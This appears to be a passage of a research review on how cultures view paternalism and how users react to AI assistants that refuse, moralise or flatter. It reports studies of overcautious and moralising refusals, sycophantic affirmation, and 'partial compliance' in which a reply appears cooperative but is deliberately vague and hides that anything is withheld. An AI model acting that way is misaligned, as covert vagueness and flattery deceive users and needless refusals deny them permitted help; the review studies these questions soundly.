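| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

Among the Korean Americans, 57% wanted the family to decide about life support, as did 45% of the Mexican Americans. At least 90% of every group thought the doctor should tell the family about the illness, so the groups disagreed only about whether the doctor should also tell the patient. Ethnicity predicted the answers better than income, education or religion did.

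Ethnicity was still a poor guide to any one person's views. More than a quarter of the Korean Americans chose the patient as the decision-maker, and about a third of the European Americans did not. Among Korean Americans, 25% of those over 80 favoured telling the patient the diagnosis, compared with 52% of the younger ones. Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with English speakers seem to have adopted only part of the individual model. They were more likely to favour telling the patient (83% against 60%), but no more likely to want the patient to decide about life support.

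The respondents were elderly residents of one American county thirty years ago, so their answers can't represent Korea or Mexico today. The American norm of telling patients their diagnosis is also recent. In 1961, according to a survey that Blackhall and colleagues cite, 90% of US doctors did not tell patients that they had cancer. When researchers repeated the survey in 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them.

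*Experiences and attitudes of patients with terminal cancer and their family caregivers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2010) reports a questionnaire survey of 619 terminally ill patients in South Korea and of their family caregivers. Most people in both groups preferred that patients be told they were dying. Patients who knew had less emotional distress and a better quality of life, but doctors and relatives may have been more willing to tell patients who were coping well.

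In Hong Kong, many families object to telling the patient the diagnosis, and doctors often go along with them. But Tse, Chong and Fok (2004), in *Breaking bad news*, cite a population study in which most people wanted to be told, and they argue that Chinese ideas about autonomy and avoiding harm do not justify withholding the diagnosis. In Singapore, *Some Unresolved Ethical Challenges in Healthcare Decision-Making* reports that people have become less willing to accept not being told, though relatives and doctors still sometimes collude to hide a diagnosis.

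So an assistant that defers to "the culture" in such a case may in practice be deferring to the relatives. The same person can hold both views. For example, a woman who would hide a diagnosis from her father may well want to be told her own. *Factors underlying surrogate medical decision-making in middle eastern and east Asian women* found a gap between how participants would make decisions for someone else and how they wanted others to make decisions for them.

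Doctors also misjudge what their patients want to know. In *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, 20.9% of doctors believed their patients wanted to know only about curable disease, but 5.7% of patients said they did.

Families that object to immediate disclosure also don't always want permanent secrecy. In *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, 41 relatives of cancer patients in China described deciding together, negotiating with the hospital, breaking the news themselves, and adjusting how much they said as treatment went on. An assistant that treated the woman's note as a request to deceive her father permanently could misread a family that planned to tell him the following week.

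*Who Decides* (2018) is the most direct challenge to a simple contrast between East and West. Dana Alden and colleagues surveyed about 290 middle-aged city dwellers in each of seven countries: Australia, China, India, Malaysia, South Korea, Thailand and the United States. Participants read six medical scenarios of varying seriousness and said how much they would want their family involved. Differences between people in the same country mattered more than the stereotypes suggest. In every country, people who saw themselves as more bound up with others wanted more family involvement. Alden and colleagues advise doctors not to use a patient's culture to guess what the patient wants. A replication with 2,750 people in Austria, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States found the same main result.

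### When a mother chooses

The medical studies record what people approve of, while two experiments in *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (Iyengar and Lepper, 1999) measured what people do when someone else chooses for them. In one, children aged seven to nine in the United States worked on word puzzles. Some chose the type of puzzle themselves, some had it chosen by the experimenter, and a third group was told that their mother had chosen it.

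European American children were most motivated when they chose for themselves, and they lost interest when either the experimenter or their mother chose for them. Asian American children were most motivated when they thought their mother had chosen. In the other experiment, which used a computer game, they responded similarly to choices made by classmates.

The experimenter's choice is the more useful comparison for an assistant. According to the summary of the puzzle experiment in *To increase engagement, offer less*, children in general worked harder at a puzzle they had chosen than at one the experimenter had assigned, though this effect was smaller among Asian American children. Their effort rose when a trusted person chose the puzzle, but not when a stranger did.

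Xue-hua Bao and Shui-fong Lam refined this finding in 2008 with Chinese children. In three small experiments, freedom of choice mattered less to children who were close to the adult choosing for them than to children who weren't. This suggests that the relationship explains much of what the original study seemed to attribute to culture, though Bao and Lam didn't compare their participants with children elsewhere.

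*The effects of choice on intrinsic motivation and related outcomes* (2008), a meta-analysis of 41 studies, found that having a choice generally improves motivation, effort and performance, and that it affects children's motivation more than adults'. This supports the broad claim that people like to choose, but it is weaker evidence on whether a trusted person's choice can work as well. Neither the meta-analysis nor the puzzle experiments concern moral decisions. A child who happily solves a puzzle her mother picked might, as an adult, resent her mother's opinion about a job.

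### Nudges

A *nudge* arranges a choice in a way that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the incentives. A canteen might put fruit at eye level, or an employer might enrol staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out. The term comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who call the approach "libertarian paternalism". Dworkin doubts that it is paternalism, since a warning on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty. An AI assistant does something similar when it complies but adds a comment, or lists one option before another.

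For *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?* (2017), Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber surveyed nationally representative samples in Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Russia, South Africa and South Korea. They found strong majority support for nudges everywhere except Japan, with the highest approval in China and South Korea. Researchers often class all three East Asian countries as collectivist, so collectivism can't explain why Japan differs so much from the other two.

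Trust may explain more. *Trusting nudges?* (Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser, 2018), a follow-up with surveys in five countries, including Belgium, Denmark and South Korea, found that people who trusted public institutions were more likely to approve of nudges. If the same holds for assistants, the relevant attitude would be trust in an AI company, often a foreign one, and how much people in a country trust their own government may not predict that.

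The surveys also covered goals that few people oppose. *Behavioral economics and public opinion* describes all 15 as nudges for health, safety and the environment, tested in 18 nations. Approval is less stable when people disagree about the goal. Dworkin's entry cites experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum in which people on the political left supported a nudge when the example served a liberal agenda and opposed it when the example served a conservative one. People on the right did the opposite. Pushback on values arises when users and assistants disagree about goals, so approval of nudges such as calorie labels probably overstates how readily people would accept such pushback.

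The widest comparison, *Paternalism Across the World* by Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, surveyed about 60,000 people in 58 countries. According to the study's registration, *Paternalistic Preferences Across the World* (2022), each participant was randomly assigned one of two questions about government interventions. One question was about "soft" interventions, which influence people's choices, and the other was about "hard" interventions, which limit those choices.

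Worldwide, people preferred soft paternalism to hard paternalism. The gap between the two was larger where people were more economically secure and democracy was better established, and views also varied with age, education and religiosity. Most of the same researchers ran a separate experiment with 14,000 Americans. Urban (2025) reports that it found strong support for giving people information and considerable resistance to taking away their freedom to choose.

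If they apply to AI assistants, these results suggest that people in more places would accept a comment or a reframing than a refusal, and that countries might differ most over refusals. But the 58-country survey asked about governments, which can fine people and ban things. An assistant's refusal falls somewhere between the survey's two categories.

### From mothers and doctors to software

People who let a mother or a doctor decide for them usually have reasons that don't apply to an assistant. A mother has known her child for years and will live with the result. A doctor has examined the patient and holds a licence that can be revoked. An assistant has no such history with the user, and if its advice turns out badly, there is nobody in particular to hold responsible. Mill's exception for strong personal attachment would not cover an assistant either.

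Social distance may also change how people interfere. *Far from free* (2025) gave a representative sample of Americans the chance to restrict other people's choices, and varied how socially close the other person was. Participants restricted close and distant people equally often, but they followed what they believed the person wanted when the person was close, and their own preferences when the person was distant. The people who set an assistant's rules are distant from nearly all of its users. If they behave the same way, the sister has some reason to suspect that a refusal "for her own good" reflects someone else's idea of a good life.

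Some users already resist giving an assistant this kind of authority. In the online discussions that *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) analyses, several people questioned whether anybody should seek moral or religious guidance from AI, and some pointed to biases from its training. Several also worried that it would reinforce what people already believed instead of challenging it. These concerns are compatible, since a user can want an assistant to argue with them without accepting that it has any right to decide for them.

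Other people do defer to software. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations, some more than 200 exchanges long, in which users asked Claude about their spending, dating, careers and gaming with questions such as "is this okay". Claude told them what they "should" and "must" do, and they often answered "you're right" or "I'll do it" and adopted its moral vocabulary. So deference doesn't strictly require accountability or a shared past. But these users had asked for a verdict, which is a kind of consent, so their behaviour doesn't show how they would have reacted to an uninvited refusal.

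Culture could also affect whether people who accept being overruled by a parent would accept it from an assistant. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) proposes that people in some societies more readily treat non-human things as social beings, and that someone surrounded by alarming stories about AI may find a reply manipulative when an optimist would find it supportive. If so, people in a society that defers heavily to parents might still grant an assistant less authority than people in a society that defers less. The framework is a theory, and nobody appears to have tested this part. A direct test would give people in several countries the same refusal, attributed to a mother, a doctor or an assistant.

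## How the wording of a refusal or criticism changes users' reactions

An assistant that declines to write the sister's email could say "I can't help with that" or "I won't help you throw away a career for your parents." Both are refusals, but the second also criticizes her choice. She might mind less if the assistant wrote part of the email, gave a reason that didn't blame her, or offered to write something else. Researchers have tested differences like these, mostly on people in the United States who were using English, and none of the experiments compared countries. Most of the refusals concerned safety or missing information. The results are therefore direct evidence about how some Americans react to a refusal, but only indirect evidence about pushback on values or about users in other countries.

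### Getting part of an answer

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States, four-fifths of them native or bilingual English speakers, to rate eight chatbot replies each. Participants imagined making each harmless-sounding request with an assigned motive. For example, they might ask how to light a fire without matches as a camper or as someone who wants to destroy evidence of a crime. Each participant had four harmless motives and four malicious ones.

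The replies took five forms. *Partial compliance* meant talking about the topic in general terms without giving usable detail, and *redirection* meant declining but offering something related. These are the average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| Reply | Ethically appropriate | Satisfying | Would use again | Frustrating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
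| Refusal with a reason | 4.5 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | 4.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Bare refusal | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the form of the reply matters far more than the user's intent. They base this on *eta squared*, the share of variation in ratings associated with one factor. For ratings of ethical appropriateness, eta squared was 21.9% for which of the five replies people saw and 0.04% for whether their motive was harmless or malicious.

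Participants' ratings did depend somewhat on whether the reply suited the user's intent. They rated replies 0.38 points less appropriate when the assistant turned down a harmless request or fully answered a malicious one. The figure for motive doesn't show this because it averages over helpful replies and refusals. Someone who thinks an assistant should help the camper and refuse the criminal would rate both of those replies high and the opposite replies low, so motive would seem to make no difference on average. Much of the 22% is the difference between getting help and not getting it, because one of the five replies was a full answer.

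Zheng and colleagues also report that participants with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals, but that comparison omits the penalty for a mismatch between motive and reply. With the penalty included, their figures imply that participants found a bare refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate when the motive was malicious. Nobody in the study was actually planning a crime, however, and a person with a sincere purpose might care much more about whether the assistant had understood it.

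Partial compliance did best among the four alternatives to a full answer, but it works by hiding the refusal. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". The vague email to the sister's employer, described earlier, would be an example. Participants rated partial compliance about as transparent as a refusal with a reason (4.4 versus 4.3), so they don't seem to have noticed that the assistant was holding anything back. Each exchange ended after one reply, so they couldn't ask a follow-up question and find out.

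An assistant could also help openly with part of a request. It might draft an email thanking the employer and asking for another week, and tell the sister that it has left out the refusal of the job. None of the five tested replies did this, so it isn't clear how much partial compliance would still appeal to users if the assistant were honest about it.

Satisfaction also depended heavily on whether the reply matched what participants expected the assistant to share. Participants rated their satisfaction and this match at the same time, so their impression of the reply could have affected both ratings. But if expectations matter this much, users in two countries might react differently to the same wording because they expected different things from the assistant.

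People making their own requests, rather than acting a part, also seem to dislike refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' replies, and found that refusals on ethical grounds did substantially worse than ordinary answers. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same site to estimate how refusals affect which models people choose. However, people who visit a website to compare models may not be typical users.

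### Giving a reason

Explaining a refusal helps, but not very much. In an earlier study, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), users found brief denials more frustrating than informative ones, and less useful and appropriate. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, adding a reason to a bare refusal raised its appropriateness rating by 0.9 points and its transparency rating by 1.5. Satisfaction rose by 0.8 but was still below 3 out of 7. People may accept that an assistant had grounds for refusing and still be annoyed that they didn't get what they wanted.

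The benefit may also wear off. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 fluent English speakers in the United States 18 questions with an AI's answers, some correct and some plausible but false. The AI refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the condition. Some participants saw only "I'm unable to answer that question", while others also saw a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

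| Condition | Refusals out of 18 | Average satisfaction with the refusals (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No refusals | 0 | – |
| Few, without a reason | 2 | 1.23 |
| Few, with a reason | 2 | 1.91 |
| Frequent, without a reason | 4 | 1.24 |
| Frequent, with a reason | 4 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for refusing clearly helped when the AI refused twice, but when it refused four times, the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. They thought the AI's answers were no more accurate when it sometimes refused than when it never did.

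The refusals hardly affected participants' overall ratings of the AI, which combined warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and intention to use it again, and were similar across the five conditions. So a user can dislike a particular refusal without wanting to give up the assistant, at least after a session of about 15 minutes.

People with a high *need for closure*, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty, were an exception. Nahar and colleagues measured this preference with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." Participants who scored high rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points above the ones that did. But they were no more dissatisfied than others with the individual refusals, and they were worse at telling false answers from correct ones.

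It is hard to say what this means for pushback on values, because the refusals in the experiment left a factual question open, and Nahar and colleagues deliberately excluded topics such as politics and religion. An assistant that objects to a user's values may sound very definite, and someone who dislikes uncertainty might even prefer a firm "that would be wrong" to a careful survey of both sides.

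The result about frequency could matter more. How often users get pushback on their values probably depends on how far those values are from the ones the assistant's developers had in mind. A user who shares the developers' values might see one objection a month, while a user from a religious or strongly family-centred community might see several a week. If repeated explanations lose their effect, the same well-worded reason could satisfy the first user and irritate the second. No experiment has tested this with pushback on values, and four refusals in one sitting are a poor approximation of months of use.

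### Refusals that blame the user

An assistant can also assign blame through the reason it gives for refusing. Suppose a man asks for help writing the message telling his sister to give up the job. If the assistant says "I'm not able to write personal messages," it attributes the refusal to its own limitations. If it says "My guidelines don't allow this," it attributes the refusal to the company's rules. If it says "It's wrong to pressure her like this," it faults his request and, by implication, him.

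In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals by the reason the model gave. They sent 16 models 200 harmful prompts drawn from public collections of test prompts and real user requests. The examples they print are in English. The models refused 77% of the time, giving a moral reason in 70% of those refusals, no reason in 23%, their rules in 6% and a lack of ability in 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a moral reason 92% of the time, while GPT-4o, an older model, usually gave none.

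Human speakers often soften a refusal to help the other person save face, but the models seldom did. They almost never led up to a refusal gradually, and none hedged. Li and colleagues also followed models from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, over time. Those released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those released by early 2026 did so in at most 4%.

Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language chatbots use to refuse "unsafe" requests and found that they tend to apologise first and then moralise, advising users about what is "important" and "not appropriate". The later findings about apologies suggest that newer assistants may moralise without apologising first.

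Offering an alternative can soften a refusal or make it more insulting. The models in the study by Li and colleagues offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals and gave some safer information or guidance in 39%. But they also often presented an alternative as the morally better choice. "I could write to her about sharing the care" and "A more respectful approach would be to ask her what she wants" both offer the brother a different message, but the second also implies that he has been disrespectful. This may partly explain why redirection did no better than a plain explanation in the American ratings, though Zheng and colleagues didn't test the two kinds of redirection separately.

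Even concern can sound like an accusation. When a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues argue that this sort of sympathy treats the request as a symptom. An assistant could do the same to the sister by suggesting a counsellor if she finds it hard to say no to her family. The suggestion would sound kind, but it would treat her sense of duty as a psychological problem. I would guess that this offends more people where most families share her view of duty.

 

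Li and colleagues studied what models wrote, so their results don't show whether people felt accused. Their prompts were also requests for serious wrongdoing, which many people would want an assistant to condemn. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots in ethically sensitive conversations sometimes moralised rigidly and sometimes let their objections fade, and that such failures became more likely as the simulated user grew more emotional. Because an AI played the user, this study also can't show how a person would have reacted.

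To avoid blaming the user, an assistant could cite its company's rules instead of a moral reason. This would spare the brother a judgement on his character, but he might ask why a company in another country has a rule about his family. Societies could well differ in which of the two bothers people more. An experiment could test this by giving people in several countries the same refusal with a moral reason, a company rule or no reason.

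### Disagreeing without refusing

An assistant can do everything users ask and still tell them they are wrong. Before the live conversations described earlier, Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) ran an experiment with 804 people using written disputes from an English-language Reddit forum. In each dispute, the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being the poster and read an AI reply that either affirmed their conduct or agreed with the forum.

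People who read the affirming reply rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about one and a half points less willing to repair the relationship. Both gaps were much smaller in the live conversations (about half a point for repairing the relationship), so people seem harder to sway about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. The effect of affirmation held whether the researchers made the reply sound human or machine-like.

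One possible explanation is that the affirming version was less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider their point of view. This suggests that an assistant might push back effectively by asking the brother how his sister would read the message, without telling him that he is being unfair. But this analysis of the replies was exploratory, and the experiment did not test the effect of considering the other person's perspective separately from the effect of passing judgement.

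People generally prefer affirmation to disagreement, but they don't seem to want ever more of it. In the policy discussions that Naveed and Fain ran with Americans in English, satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 for the disagreeing version of the assistant and 4.41 for the version with no instructions. The two versions instructed to be agreeable did no better than the uninstructed one, which was already very agreeable and sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of test questions.

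In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made decisions about things like investing, forecasting and sharing money with a stranger, some of them after talking to an AI. When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic than usual, participants found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. There was weaker evidence that they were also less keen to use it again.

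In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report five studies of US adults. In one, 500 people talked briefly about a personal problem with an affirming, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

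These results are compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues removed validating language from the neutral assistant's replies, which made it less warm than the assistants most people use. Users may like roughly the amount of affirmation they are used to and miss it when it is gone. The challenging assistant was instructed to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning, which is a rather blunt form of pushback, so its results don't show how people would react to gentle reframing.

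On a test in which a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Naveed and Fain's disagreeing version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the uninstructed version and 8.7% for the most agreeable one. The disagreeing version was also the least popular, but accuracy and approval were measured on different tasks, so this doesn't mean that participants knowingly preferred wrong answers. The comparison is even weaker for pushback on values, because questions about values often have no agreed answer.

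### After the first reaction

In the longest of these experiments, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to an affirming, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant were asked to have twelve conversations about personal matters. In many of these, the user was considering doing something unwise or unkind, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help somebody.

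In session after session, participants with the affirming assistant felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. But by the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those with the neutral assistant (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with others as before, and their intellectual humility was no different.

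Being challenged for three weeks doesn't seem to have made people quit. About 84% of those with an assistant completed all twelve sessions, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the three versions. Participants were paid, so this is weak evidence about whether they would have kept using a challenging assistant by choice. The affirming assistant also didn't improve their emotional well-being more than the other two did.

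The experiments by Cheng and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism, but an additional study by Ibrahim and colleagues helps to do so. In that study of 1,099 people, one conversation with an affirming assistant did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. So much of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the critical replies. That would suggest that pushback can change minds, although the two teams measured different things.

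Conlon and Schwardmann found that even a sycophantic assistant can move people away from where they started. Their standard AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. Yet people who began with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had not talked to an AI. This held about equally for moral and other decisions. Of the 249 researchers they asked to predict the result, 82% expected the AI to drive people further apart.

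Opinions moved closer together when the AI stated more facts and a larger share of opposing arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that flattery made criticism easier to accept. If they are right, adding praise to an objection may improve users' ratings of the assistant without making the objection more persuasive.

Criticism doesn't always improve what people produce, either. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people in the United States write two emails in English and revise them with an assistant's feedback. People who used the disagreeing version added about 15 words on average, compared with about 7 for those who used the mildly agreeable one, but their finished emails were no better.

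Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the three-week effects could differ in size or direction where people have other norms about support. Americans in their studies said they looked to friends and family more than to AI for emotional support and reassurance, and the affirming assistant supplied both. Psychologists have found that Russians treat unrequested advice as an ordinary part of friendship, and people with that norm might see an assistant that argues back as more like a friend.

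## What users in different countries say they want from assistants

The experiments on wording show how some Americans react to particular replies. Researchers have studied what people elsewhere want mostly through interviews, rating tasks and opinion polls. These give direct evidence of what people say they want from AI, but none of the large studies described here asked people in different countries whether an assistant should challenge their own values, so any conclusion about pushback on values is an inference.

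### Too restrictive or too agreeable

The largest collection of answers comes from Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026). For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, which interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. It asked what they hoped AI would do for them, and later whether AI could develop in ways that would go against that hope or their values. Claude then sorted the answers into types of concern, and people raised 2.3 concerns on average.

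Of the respondents, 11.7% worried about overrestriction, which Anthropic defines to include excessive safety measures, and 10.8% worried about sycophancy, which it defines to include encouraging delusions. Many more (26.7%) worried about unreliability.

Worries about too much resistance and too little were about equally common. This doesn't show that Claude strikes the right balance or that its users fall into two opposing camps. The question was about how AI might develop, so the answers aren't necessarily complaints about replies people had received. Overrestriction also includes cases that needn't involve values, such as a security researcher who can't get a technical answer, and sycophancy can include giving way on a plain fact.

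Concerns about overrestriction and sycophancy can be compatible. One American whose answer illustrates overrestriction feared an AI "too timid, too smoothed, too optimized for avoiding discomfort", and might welcome an assistant that argued back. Another American, quoted on sycophancy, said Claude had reinforced a distorted view of their family and "should have been more critical of me". An assistant that refused less and disagreed more might suit both.

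Some people valued AI because it didn't judge them. An office worker in Brazil found it easier to learn from AI than from friends or family because its feedback was friendly and free of judgement. But someone who wants to learn without being judged may still accept questions about how they treat other people. When a friendship became strained, a South Korean user talked to Claude instead of the friend because Claude seemed to understand. The user lost the friend and regretted having turned to Claude.

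The article's text discusses regional differences in several concerns, but not in these two. Such figures would probably be hard to interpret anyway, because 18% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa had no concerns at all, compared with 8% in North America. If fewer people there worried about overrestriction, it might only mean that they raised fewer concerns of every kind. It would be fairer to compare each concern's share of all the concerns raised in a region.

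People's hopes also varied. In East Asia, 19% most wanted AI to help with personal transformation, for example as a guide, coach or source of support, compared with 14% worldwide. Someone who wants a coach has arguably given some permission for correction, but this category also includes companionship and help with mental health. East Asians were also the most likely to hope for financial independence, which they often connected with duties to their families. One Korean user wanted money to look after their parents in retirement. An assistant that treated this duty as a burden to escape would misunderstand why the user wanted the money.

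The worldwide percentages mostly reflect richer regions. About 23,000 of the interviews were with people in North America and 15,000 with people in Western Europe, together nearly half the total. Only about 2,000 were with people in Sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so the East Asian figures provide little evidence about people there.

Anthropic also notes that these were active users who already found AI valuable. People who had left Claude because it lectured them or agreed with everything they said would not have been invited, so both concerns could be more common among everyone who has tried an assistant. Participants may also have been more polite than usual because they were describing their worries about AI to Claude.

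### Choosing between replies

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries judged actual replies, whereas interviews record what comes to mind when people think about AI in general. Each person read 5 to 20 invented requests on topics where people's values differ, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their choices. Three of the replies reflected different opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

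To compare these rankings with the rules in its Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to those rules. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on requests involving expressing uncertainty, not overstepping, fairness and objectivity. People disagreed with the model mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

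This last area is close to value pushback. Debunking a conspiracy theory corrects a factual claim, but a believer may hear it as an attack on their whole worldview. The published summary doesn't state whether participants wanted more or less criticism than the rules allow.

The 80% figure probably makes the rules look more popular than they are. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had been trained on data related to human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training. And since about a third of the participants lived in the United States, agreement could be much lower in a small country without changing the average much.

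Like the people in the surveys on norm violations, participants were judging how to treat someone else. Their rankings show whether a bystander finds a reply appropriate, but not whether people would trust or keep using an assistant that spoke to them that way.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later data release from the same project, adds the criteria that participants used for each request. Each participant rated six possible criteria from −10 (a reply should avoid this) to 10 (a reply should do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the data contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests.

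One request came from a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to know how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants favored stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral tone that neither scolded nor applauded him. They rated simply helping him stay within the law negatively. An assistant could satisfy all three preferences by saying, "I won't help with this, because it would be unfair to the women who apply," without commenting on his character.

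Another user asked for the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage of one man to several wives) in rural Senegal. Two criteria conflicted, as one called for leaving out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and the other called for pointing out patriarchal power and the possible drawbacks for women. Both had positive scores, but when a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it, so a positive score may represent a single opinion.

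Hitzig and colleagues also produced a shorter version of the data, with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request. For the polygyny request, these included a neutral, culturally sensitive tone and a mention of the effects on gender equality. A user who wanted only the economics could still take that mention as criticism.

In a third request, a parent wanted help talking to their child about "our beliefs on being gay". The short list included a non-judgmental tone and no personal opinions, but also an affirmation that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional religious beliefs would take this affirmation as pushback on their values. Countries also differ most on this kind of judgement. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 94% of Swedes but only 7% of Nigerians said that society should accept homosexuality.

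OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking nevertheless met all four criteria. It offered separate scripts for affirming and traditional parents, and in the traditional one the parent tells the child that they would be loved just the same if they were gay. Many parents of either kind might accept this, although Hitzig and colleagues recognise that a norm of unconditional love may itself be culturally loaded. They suggest that anyone who objects to a criterion can remove it and see whether the ranking of models changes.

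The published results aren't broken down by country. An average of 16.7 people judged each request. If a third of them lived in the United States, about eleven would be from the other 18 countries, or less than one person per country. That is too few to compare how Kenyans and Chileans would answer the manager. But the data are public, and combining hundreds of requests might let researchers test whether people in some countries object more often to unrequested moral commentary.

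Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the criteria worked for other people by showing new replies to 685 of the original participants and to 297 newcomers from 31 countries. In both groups, people preferred the reply that better fitted the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. So the criteria didn't obviously fail in the more widely spread group, but they didn't predict any one person's choice well. They matched the whole group's combined ranking about 75% of the time, which suggests that averaging hides a good deal of individual disagreement.

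### What people would let AI produce

Polls about free speech reach people who have never used Claude or ChatGPT. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, commissioned surveys in 33 countries, which the polling company YouGov and its partners carried out in October 2024. Most questions concerned what people should be allowed to say. A few concerned what generative AI should be able to create, and who should regulate it. The full report is by Skaaning and Krishnarajan (2025), in *Who in The World Supports Free Speech?*

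Majorities in every country supported free speech in general, with average support across the questions ranging from 54% to 88%. People were much less tolerant of AI-generated content. FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators* reports that fewer than half in every country supported letting AI generate content that might, for instance, offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Deepfakes of politicians had the least support, at no more than 38% in any country.

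Americans may be much more willing to tolerate offensive statements than to let AI produce them. According to Reason's *Survey*, 80% of Donald Trump's voters and 74% of Kamala Harris's voters would tolerate statements that offend their religion. If people who voted for neither candidate have similar views, and fewer than half of Americans would let AI produce such statements, the gap is roughly 25 points or more. 21.5% of Americans tolerated AI content such as deepfakes of politicians, and 53% supported government regulation of what AI generates.

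People might make this distinction for several reasons. A citizen who insults the flag is expressing an opinion and can be held responsible for it, while an AI system has no opinion to express and can produce thousands of insults in a few hours. Some people may also see AI as a company's product and expect the company to answer for what it says.

A country's support for free speech also does not reliably predict its views on deepfakes. The Wire's *India Ranks 24th Among 33 Countries in Index* names some of the countries most and least tolerant of them, and the table compares those positions with the countries' places in the think tank's overall ranking.

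| Country | Rank for supporting free speech (out of 33) | Tolerance of AI deepfakes of politicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungary | 3 | Among the highest |
| Venezuela | 5 | Among the lowest |
| Chile | 6 | Among the lowest |
| United Kingdom | 7 | Among the lowest |
| South Korea | 12 | Among the highest |
| France | 14 | Among the lowest |
| Germany | 15 | Among the lowest |
| Taiwan | 17 | Among the highest |
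| India | 24 | Among the highest |
| Indonesia | 30 | Among the highest |

The five least tolerant countries are all in the top half of the free speech ranking. Individualism doesn't explain the pattern well, because Chile and Venezuela, which researchers usually class as collectivist, are alongside the United Kingdom. Tolerance in India and Indonesia is high only relative to other countries, since most people there opposed deepfakes too.

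Views on who should set the limits varied less. According to FIRE, the most popular answer in every country except Taiwan was that governments and technology companies should both regulate AI. Newsreel Asia's *Where Does India Stand in Free Speech Ranking?* (2025) reports that notable shares of people in India, Pakistan and Venezuela wanted no regulation. Venezuelans' answers may still be consistent, since a person can dislike deepfakes and not trust the government to decide which pictures of politicians are fake.

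The survey asked what AI should be able to create, not how it should treat the person using it, so wanting limits on AI doesn't necessarily mean accepting pushback on one's own values. Someone who opposes deepfakes is probably thinking of other people's requests and wants to protect whoever would be deceived or insulted. They could be content with an assistant that replied "I can't make that" and said nothing more.

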